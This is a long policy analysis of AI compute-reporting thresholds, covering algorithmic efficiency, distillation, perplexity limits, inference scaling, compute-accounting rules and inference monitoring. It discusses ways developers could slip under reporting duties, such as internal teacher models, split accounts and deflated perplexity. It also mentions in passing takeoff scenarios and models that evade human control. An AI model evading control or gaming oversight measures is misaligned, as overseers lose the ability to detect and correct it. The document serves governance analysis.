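People who call a policy "no-regret" may mean different things. The strictest meaning is dominance, which means that the policy is at least as good as the alternative in every scenario and better in some. A weaker claim is that the policy has low maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the best policy for that scenario. Such a policy may do worse in some scenarios, but never by much. The phrase can also mean that a policy preserves options, so that a government can still choose between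 several responses later.

The World Bank definition quoted earlier requires a measure to be justified in every plausible future, which is close to dominance. In their 23 recommendations, Fist, Khan and their co-authors prefer the term "low-regret", which suggests low maximum regret. Winter and Bullock mainly care about options.

An example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Each number is an illustrative score out of 100 for how well things turn out, with the regret in brackets.

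| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff among several companies | Fast takeoff in one company | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 82 (0) | 47 (0) | 19 (1) | 1 |
| No reporting | 80 (2) | 40 (7) | 20 (0) | 7 |

On these numbers, reporting is not dominant, because it does slightly worse in a fast takeoff inside one company. But its maximum regret is only 1 point, compared with 7 without reporting. It also does better on average unless the one-company case is very likely. Even if the only other possibility were a slow takeoff, where reporting gains just 2 points, the one-company case would need a probability above two-thirds for reporting to do worse on average.

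Someone who doubts that any takeoff will happen could add a fourth column for no takeoff, where the net loss from reporting would be its cost minus any everyday benefits. Governments can test policies against more futures than these, such as the five in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

The table leaves out the value of keeping options open, which depends on what happens after the first decision. A government can stop collecting reports at any time, but it cannot collect the ones it missed. Marsh similarly argues that delay makes a complete count of chips harder, because the world contains more of them every year and China makes more of its own. That is a reason to start before anyone is sure the records will be needed.

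Not everyone wants the government to have more options. Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian may worry the government will imagine problems that justify using them. Winter and Bullock answer that reports don't give the government power to stop anything, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. The first point is right, but a list of every large data centre would also be useful to a government that wanted to take them over, so how valuable the list is depends partly on who holds it.

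### When a report is worth having

The scores for reporting come from a standard idea in decision theory: information has value only if it could change a decision. An accurate report that leaves officials doing exactly what they would have done anyway is worth nothing, and somebody still had to write it. In its simplest form:

value of reporting = chance that it changes a decision × improvement when it does − cost

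Suppose reporting costs 1 point in every scenario. In a slow takeoff, the reports have a 50% chance of leading to a better rule, which improves the outcome by 6 points:

0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2

In a fast takeoff the stakes are higher, so a better decision is worth 40 points. Say there is a 40% chance that officials step in at all, and that without reports they would concentrate on the wrong company half the time. With several companies in the race, reports then change the decision for the better in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases:

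0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7

If a single company is far ahead, everyone may already know which one it is. Officials would call the same people with or without a report, and the chance of a changed decision could fall to zero:

0 × 40 − 1 = −1

This is the cell that the rule puts in doubt. It is also the most pessimistic version, since officials who know the company may still not know its sites. Reporting would break even here with a 1 in 40 chance that a report improves the decision, and any higher chance would make reporting better in all three columns. Winter and Bullock similarly say that a 5% chance of helping would justify a policy even if the money were otherwise wasted. With stakes this high, almost any harmless measure passes such a test, so it matters a great deal whether the measure really is harmless.

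AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers a practical way to look for that 1 in 40. People who propose a policy write a plausible story in which it changes what happens, then ask how contrived they had to make the story. In the paper's example, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI system to speed up its research fifty-fold without knowing whether the system is safe, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The AI Futures Project argues that a law making developers liable for harm would not change what OpenBrain does next.

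Compute reporting does not do much better in this story. American officials would hardly need a report to know about OpenBrain, and American reports would contain nothing about the Chinese rival, whose progress determines whether OpenBrain can stop without falling behind. Reporting would matter only in a different story, perhaps one where a company that few officials are watching has to declare beforehand that it is moving most of its chips from serving customers to training. That is plausible, but the report would have to arrive in time.

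Somebody also has to be able to act on the report. BIS's draft rule would have produced declarations but gave BIS no power to halt a run, and the FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem. By the value-of-information rule, each would be worth more combined with the other.

Reports can even make a decision worse, because real officials, unlike perfectly rational ones, may not ignore useless information. They might see no large new run in the latest reports and assume that nothing is happening. Suppose that in the one-company case this mistake also loses 40 points. If the chance of making it is 15%, the regret from reporting rises to 1 + 0.15 × 40 = 7, which equals the maximum regret without reports. Above 15%, having no reports would have the lower maximum regret.

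## Do cheaper training methods let dangerous models fall below the reporting line?

Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute, but the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one of 10^26 stay fixed. A model that would have crossed one of these thresholds a few years ago may now fall below it, so officials may be wrong to relax when the latest reports show no large runs.

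### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. It improves when researchers find better model structures, better ways of adjusting the parameters, or a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Cheaper chips lower the price of a FLOP but not the number of FLOP a model needs, so they cannot by themselves bring a model below a compute threshold.

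Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually take the improvement in models over some period, subtract what the growth in compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did this for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, often rounded to three, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

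At threefold a year, the time for a tenfold drop is:

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

At the current rate of progress, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If progress ran ten times faster, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research, the drop would take about two and a half months, less than the three months between reports under the BIS draft rule.

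In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) checked the estimate by training small models with and without particular innovations and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten. The paper writes the saving as a function f(C), so that if the old method needs C FLOP, the new one needs C / f(C). Earlier work had mostly treated f as a constant.

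Gundlach and colleagues then compared two model structures across a range of sizes: the transformer, which nearly all large language models use, and the LSTM, which it displaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one and, by their curves, about 350-fold at 2023 training budgets. A later correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data also helped more at larger scales. The progress they could reconstruct totals 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They also cite a statistical critique suggesting that the figure of 22,000 may be about ten times too high, which would leave a total not far from theirs.

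| Estimate | Yearly saving | Time for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of their range | 256-fold | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of their range | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |

The lower figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Both studies also stop in 2023, before developers put much compute into reinforcement learning.

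If compute savings depend on scale, they are greatest for developers who already work near the thresholds and smallest for people with a few chips. Gundlach and colleagues think that, at a scale of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware. The compute needed for a given ability could then fall below 10^25 FLOP fairly soon but still take many years to come within a hobbyist's reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, mainly assumes that new methods help equally at every scale but allows that the gains may grow with training compute.

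Scale dependence also makes it hard to write a yearly adjustment to the threshold into law. When two changes account for most of a decade's progress, a threshold may stay roughly right for several years and then be far too high after one discovery. The measured rate of progress also depends on which method is used for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, need about half the compute of ordinary transformers at any size, so measured against transformers, efficiency doubles once and then stops improving. Measured against LSTMs, the same series of models appears to improve by 63% a year, but only because the models get larger.

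### Who reaches an ability, and who reaches it first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money, including the developers who already spend the most.

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same capability will take 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years. Chips would also provide about twice as much compute per dollar, on the trend Pilz and colleagues give for 2006 to 2021, so the run would cost roughly $5 million. Far more organisations can afford $5 million than $100 million. But the original developer could now buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP for $100 million and get ten times as much out of each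 FLOP. It will probably also spend more. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will grow from 10^26 to about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP over the same period.

The access effect matters most for misuse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company, the danger grows with the number of people who can build or obtain such a model, and most of them will eventually work below any threshold. The performance effect matters for new dangers, such as a model that evades human control or one that can take over AI research. The largest spenders will probably encounter these first, in runs far above 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore keeps much of its value for addressing takeoff risks, even as methods improve.

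Reports on the largest runs can still help officials prepare for misuse, because they show roughly how long it will be before others can build similar models. If a developer finds a dangerous hacking ability in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year, others could match it with 10^26 FLOP in about two years and with 10^25 in about four. Officials could use that time to get software repaired. Pilz and colleagues want governments to share information with large developers for this reason, though they warn that attack may be much easier than defence in some fields, including biology.

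The delay may be longer or much shorter than the arithmetic suggests. Leading companies keep some of their best methods secret, which slows everyone else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers still catch up in the long run, as long as shared progress does not stop completely. If a company publishes its model's parameters, anyone can skip the training, and there is no delay. A leader's advantage also matters less once a weaker model is good enough to do the harm.

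### DeepSeek and learning from other models

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested the EU's number before the duty to notify had even begun. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

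DeepSeek trained its model with about a third of the compute set as the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model did better on most tests than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek's.

The company estimated that the training cost about $5.6 million, which covers rented time for the official run but not earlier research and experiments. Its cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips had a rated speed of around 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, a fiftieth of the level at which BIS would have asked a US company to declare a cluster. So neither half of the draft US rule would have covered a US developer that trained a model this way. In Europe, the Commission would have had to learn of such a model from something other than a notification by the developer.

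A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length, along with several small models made by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. After distillation, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

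Distillation takes very little compute. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, training on all of them once would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. Generating the examples would take even less, so the total would stay far below the threshold even though EU law counts the compute used to produce synthetic training data.

However, someone has to train the strong model first, and officials who receive a report on that run would at least know that imitations may follow. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but where the original's outputs are for sale, the two years in the earlier calculation could shrink to a few months.

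### More and more models above the line

A fixed threshold can also become too low to be useful, since developers spend more every year and each dollar buys more FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold. It assumes that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year, assigns 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023.

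Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. In April 2025, when they made the forecast, there were about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models, so they probably miss some less prominent models, but they also include some that will never be sold in Europe or America.

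This growth is manageable for a reporting duty. Going from 30 models to 165 in under four years means roughly one new notice every ten days, with more towards the end, and a small office can read that many. The greater burden comes from the other duties that European law attaches to the same threshold, which include testing each model, reducing its risks and protecting its parameters. If companies complain about those duties, lawmakers may raise the threshold for all of them, reporting included, and lose the notices for models that fall below it. A separate reporting threshold would avoid this.

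### Is a crude filter good enough?

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that governments had given little justification for choosing thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Better data, further training after pretraining and more compute when a model is used all make models more capable without adding much to the total that regulators count.

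Hooker also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion, within a year of Falcon's release. This comparison is less damaging to compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest, because Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon. Llama 3 had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute, though that is still a large reduction in a few months.

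Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the link between compute and risk over time. They reply that Hooker mistakes the purpose of a threshold, which they see as only a first filter. Tests of the model itself are then used to determine what precautions it needs. They add that efficiency gains come gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and that a developer who deliberately cuts compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model.

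Heim and Koessler's answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, because a closer review can clear them, but it does much less about dangerous models below it, which never get that review. They leave part of this problem to other laws and to special thresholds for particular fields. Biden's executive order had one, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it would not have covered a general-purpose model like V3.

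Hooker's criticism is decisive if officials treat the absence of a report as a sign that a model is safe. Reporting is still useful for locating the largest training runs, provided officials keep looking for capable, unreported models by other means.

### Moving the threshold

Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. If the EU had cut its threshold to a third of its previous level each year after the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, it would have been 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when V3 appeared a year later, almost exactly the compute used to train V3. But by December 2026 the threshold would be below 4 × 10^23 FLOP, low enough to cover the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which runs on a good laptop.

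Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, society may become better at defending itself, and small companies may struggle with the paperwork. The EU can raise or lower its threshold, while the FRONTIER Act would let American officials only raise theirs.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would rise automatically as runs grow. If it included every model within one order of magnitude of the largest so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This suits the search for new dangers at the frontier, but models with older abilities would fall below the threshold even as those abilities spread, because with runs growing fourfold a year the threshold rises tenfold in about 20 months.

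The rule also requires a developer to know the size of the largest training run, which its rivals may keep secret. An agency that receives reports could publish an updated threshold each year. Even then, if one company's largest run were more than ten times the size of any competitor's, the threshold would exceed all the competitors' runs. Officials would stop receiving reports from the second- and third-place companies just when they might want to know how close those companies were to the leader.

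Another fix is to base reporting requirements on the company. Existing laws and bills use revenue or spending alongside compute, mainly to spare small firms. A government could also require any company that spends, say, $1 billion on AI development to report all its substantial training runs, even those below the compute threshold. This would cover large laboratories' efficient models and the distilled models they make for themselves. It would do little about a small firm that trains a strong model cheaply, so it works best alongside a compute threshold.

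Regulators could also adjust each compute figure for the efficiency of the training methods, which gives what researchers call effective compute. Heim and Koessler think effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure. An agency would need to know the company's methods, which are among its most closely guarded secrets, and decide what to compare them with.

### Measuring the model instead

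Tests of what a model can do come closest to the thing regulators care about, but they need a model to test. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that comes earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

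log-perplexity = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

A lower log-perplexity means that a model predicts text better. In natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's own test text. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had called for such limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

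Better training methods lower perplexity, as does more compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) use Pachocki's figures to calculate that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The figures do not separate the effects of compute and methods, but if methods account for much of the change, 2.1 years is now too long an estimate for a tenfold drop in the compute needed to reach a given performance.

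The same figures show that the measure can miss large gains in ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more able. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining scores were about the same, but on a general index of ability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. The measure would probably miss a distilled model's gains too, since a small amount of extra training on worked answers need not make the model better at predicting ordinary text.

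Comparing log-perplexity between companies takes some care because their models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 100 for each. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.63. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

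Companies could also cheat by making a model's perplexity look worse than its abilities warrant. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on text with that letter would be infinite. An auditor would spot this immediately, but detecting subtler versions would take technical skill and access to the training data. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's limits as a start, and think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared test text.

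Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw two drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Laboratories would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the wait finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share the second worry, because a company with a stock of unused methods could leap ahead once the limit was lifted, and anyone who stole those methods could do so sooner.

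Those two objections are much weaker against a duty to report perplexity than against a limit on it. A company that only has to disclose its perplexity gains little by switching to reinforcement learning and has no waiting time to fill. It might still want to look weaker than it is, and having both compute and perplexity figures would help a regulator notice. Officials can check compute figures from outside the company, but to check perplexity, someone must run the model on text the company has not seen. If a developer declared 3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored as well as rivals using ten times as much, an official could ask whether it had found a better method, learned from someone else's model or left something out of its report.

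## Does computing power spent on running models escape the reports?

A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the EU threshold however much compute people later use to run it. This matters because developers have been using inference scaling, which means letting a model work longer on each question, to get much better answers since OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

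A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, checking and correcting itself as it goes. Software can also collect a hundred answers and pick the best one, or explore many possible next steps and drop the unpromising ones. None of this changes the model's parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes:

2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

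If the model works through 10 million tokens instead, answering the question takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. That is still one five-millionth of a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Someone who cares about a few hard questions can therefore spend thousands of times more computing power on each and still use far less than it would take to train a better model.

### Inference during use and inference inside training

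In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out what this means for regulation. He distinguished inference during use, when a finished model answers questions, from inference during training, when a model produces data or task attempts that help train its successor.

Inference during use leaves a report of training compute accurate but makes it less informative. Ord suggested a rule of thumb for comparing models:

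effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its developer would not have to notify the EU, because the training run used only a tenth of the threshold.

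Ord first wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. By October he had softened the claim, writing in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) that it complicates thresholds but doesn't necessarily justify abandoning them. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones that used a lot of compute. The gains from extra inference also tend to level off, although developers keep finding ways to extend them.

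A takeoff could also be slower if AI systems need a lot of inference compute during use. If the first AI system able to replace a human researcher needs 100 times more inference compute than expected, its owner can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. The system might cost more than the researcher for a while, which would give officials time to study it.

Inference inside training could do the opposite. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, is the best-known example. A network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices. The improved network made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle over 29 million games. After three days the system beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games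 to zero.

A language model might improve in the same way if a developer trained it to directly produce answers it had previously reached only through long reasoning. Ord thought this could greatly speed up AI progress, but noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory do it successfully with language models. The method might stall after a few rounds, or work only in subjects like mathematics where a computer can check the answers.

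Generating the training examples can take almost all of the compute in such a system. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A count limited to the second step would miss 99.8% of the total. The counting rules therefore determine whether a report includes inference done during training. Under any rules, a figure filed before release can't include the compute later used to serve customers.

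### How much training can inference replace?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement that relies on such thresholds. He matched published test results from the firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's training compute figures, then grouped the results by how many tokens each model had used. For each token range, he averaged the ten best scores on four tests covering science, mathematics, expert knowledge and long documents.

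Extra tokens brought smaller and smaller gains in every six-month period he examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with about nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model did better throughout. It gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a customer-service test.

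Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, or 25 times as many tokens. But his own example gives a lower figure. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14, and log 14 ≈ 1.2

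So the example supports 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. Both are within the range of one to two that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI in 2023, but the lower figure means inference is a better substitute for training.

Counting tokens probably makes inference compute look like a worse substitute for training compute than it is. Under the usual scaling recipe, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters, so it needs about three times as much compute to generate each token. If this holds for the models in the example, the less-trained ones needed 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

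None of these exchange rates is enough to protect a threshold. Even if it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference to match one of training, 10,000 times more inference would match 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9 orders of magnitude of training, almost exactly what Ord feared. The levelling-off protects a threshold if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can't make good use of 10,000 times more tokens.

The evidence for that is decent but not strong. Each range of tokens contains different models, so some of the flattening may come from inefficient models that write needlessly long answers. Test scores also can't rise above 100%, which flattens any curve near the top. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling, where software generates many answers and keeps the best. The number of tokens at which scores peak has generally risen over time, but he says there is too little data to show whether the limits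 are easing for models with the same training compute.

He acknowledges that his evidence on inference inside training is circumstantial. He finds that developers increasingly build models smaller than would make best use of their training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has also fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Cheaper inference makes it easier to generate training data in bulk, but it also suits a company that only wants to serve more customers. Nobody can tell from public test results which of these a laboratory is doing.

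### What counts as training compute?

According to Orrick's law-firm summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the compute total under SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That list does not mention synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, so a developer could dispute whether the compute used to generate it counts.

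The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly available, including samples they discard. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning should cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

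Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The model then writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth of them:

- pretraining: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP
- writing the attempts: 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP
- training on the best tenth: 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Without the attempts it would be 7.2 × 10^24, and the developer would have nothing to report. The guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, so an honest estimate for this model could still fall below the threshold.

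Such cases used to be rare because training after pretraining took little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that this later training made up about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, while Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. A developer that reported only the pretraining of a model like Grok 4 would leave out about half the compute.

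Under the guidelines, providers also need not count safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, or the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts. If they use a larger model's answers to train a smaller one, a method called distillation, they need not count the larger model's training either. A company could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for internal use, and sell a student model whose own total is 9 × 10^24. Neither model would require a notification, since the teacher is not on the market and the student is below the threshold. The Commission could still classify the student as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, if it noticed them.

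In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose closing gaps like this by counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned versions. They point out that DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 left out the R1 model that helped train it. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for advising companies to count only complete training runs and leave out discarded branches.

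Casper and colleagues' approach is harder to apply. Research often contributes to several models, and someone has to decide how much of it to count toward each. A developer that buys answers from another company's model usually can't tell how much compute those answers took, so Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based partly on the price. They would leave out models and data that anyone can download free, because the original compute is often impossible to trace. A developer could exploit this exclusion by publishing a half-finished model and downloading it again, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

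| Work | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | The proposed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not named | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Not named | Counted, unless free and openly available |
| Abandoned versions of the model | Not counted if people only learn from them | Not named | Counted |
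| Tests done only for safety | Not counted | Not named | Not counted |
| Answering customers' questions | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The best part of the proposal for a reporting duty is an itemised account that an auditor can check. A single total doesn't show whether a developer counted its reinforcement learning or its teacher model, while a list would let officials apply the same rule to every company. Erben and colleagues suggest another check, in which providers would estimate their compute twice, once from the model's size and data and once from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The chip-based estimate usually includes all the work the chips did, so a large gap between the two estimates could reveal generation that the developer left out.

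### Could governments monitor inference directly?

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a customer can request in one call to a model, and test for dangerous abilities at that setting. This takes few resources and reveals nothing about individual customers. But an AI agent can make hundreds of calls for one task, so the total reasoning can far exceed the declared limit. Anyone who downloads an open model can also ignore the limit.

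Monitoring actual use would go further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. The large providers count tokens for every request because they bill by the token. They also know which account made each request and can limit how fast that account uses the model.

Ansari's rating makes the idea look more ready than it is. It means that a company sells something the mechanism could build on, not that a regulator could trust the results. Token counts come from the provider's own billing system, and an official can't convert them to FLOP without the number of active parameters, which many companies keep secret. None of the providers reports the energy used by each request. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer still needs years of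 research. Ansari judges none of the twenty methods adequate against a technically capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings also cover only commercial services, not models that people run on their own computers.

Inference records threaten privacy much more than training reports do, because they describe what customers did rather than one company's project. If they include the text of requests, they can contain medical questions, legal problems and business plans. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some approved customers opt out of retention. A government that wanted to inspect old requests would have to require companies to keep more records, which would be a valuable target for hackers and for officials with other purposes.

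Reporting token counts without the text would be less intrusive, and a high threshold would exempt almost all customers. Suppose providers had to name any customer that used more than 10^22 FLOP in a month, which is 50 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The rule might identify a company generating training data in bulk from someone else's model, unless the company split the work among many accounts. But a person who used 10 million tokens on each of a hundred questions about building a weapon would go unreported, because the total is only 1 billion. A threshold low enough to include that person would also include many ordinary businesses, and the token count alone wouldn't distinguish the person from them.

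Companies' own checks on dangerous requests are a more promising safeguard against misuse than compute reports to a government. To monitor takeoff, officials mainly need compute totals, which a company can provide without identifying any customer.

### Knowing who has the computing power

Inference scaling makes reports of large training runs less informative, and affects reports of who has computing power less. A report of a large run still identifies a developer worth watching, and with good counting rules it includes the inference used in training. But the size of the run is now a poorer guide to what the model can do.

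A list of who controls how many chips holds up better, because most of the same chips can train models or run them. Take the earlier site with 250 megawatts and about 200,000 H100 chips. Chips generating text often run well below their rated speed, so assume 10%. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, the site could produce:

(200,000 × 10^15 × 0.1) / (2 × 10^11) = 10^8 tokens per second

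At 100 tokens per second each, that is a million copies of the model working at once. If every task needs 100 times as many tokens, the site does the work of only 10,000. The amount of work depends on the model, but an official who knows how many chips a company has can still estimate a rough upper limit on what its AI systems can do. That limit would matter a great deal if the systems were doing AI research, and training compute figures don't provide it.

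A list of large data centres would still miss small users. Running at the same 10% of rated speed, a single server with eight H100 chips could work through the 10-million-token question from the start of this section in about 40 minutes. Anyone with such a server and a capable open model could do this.

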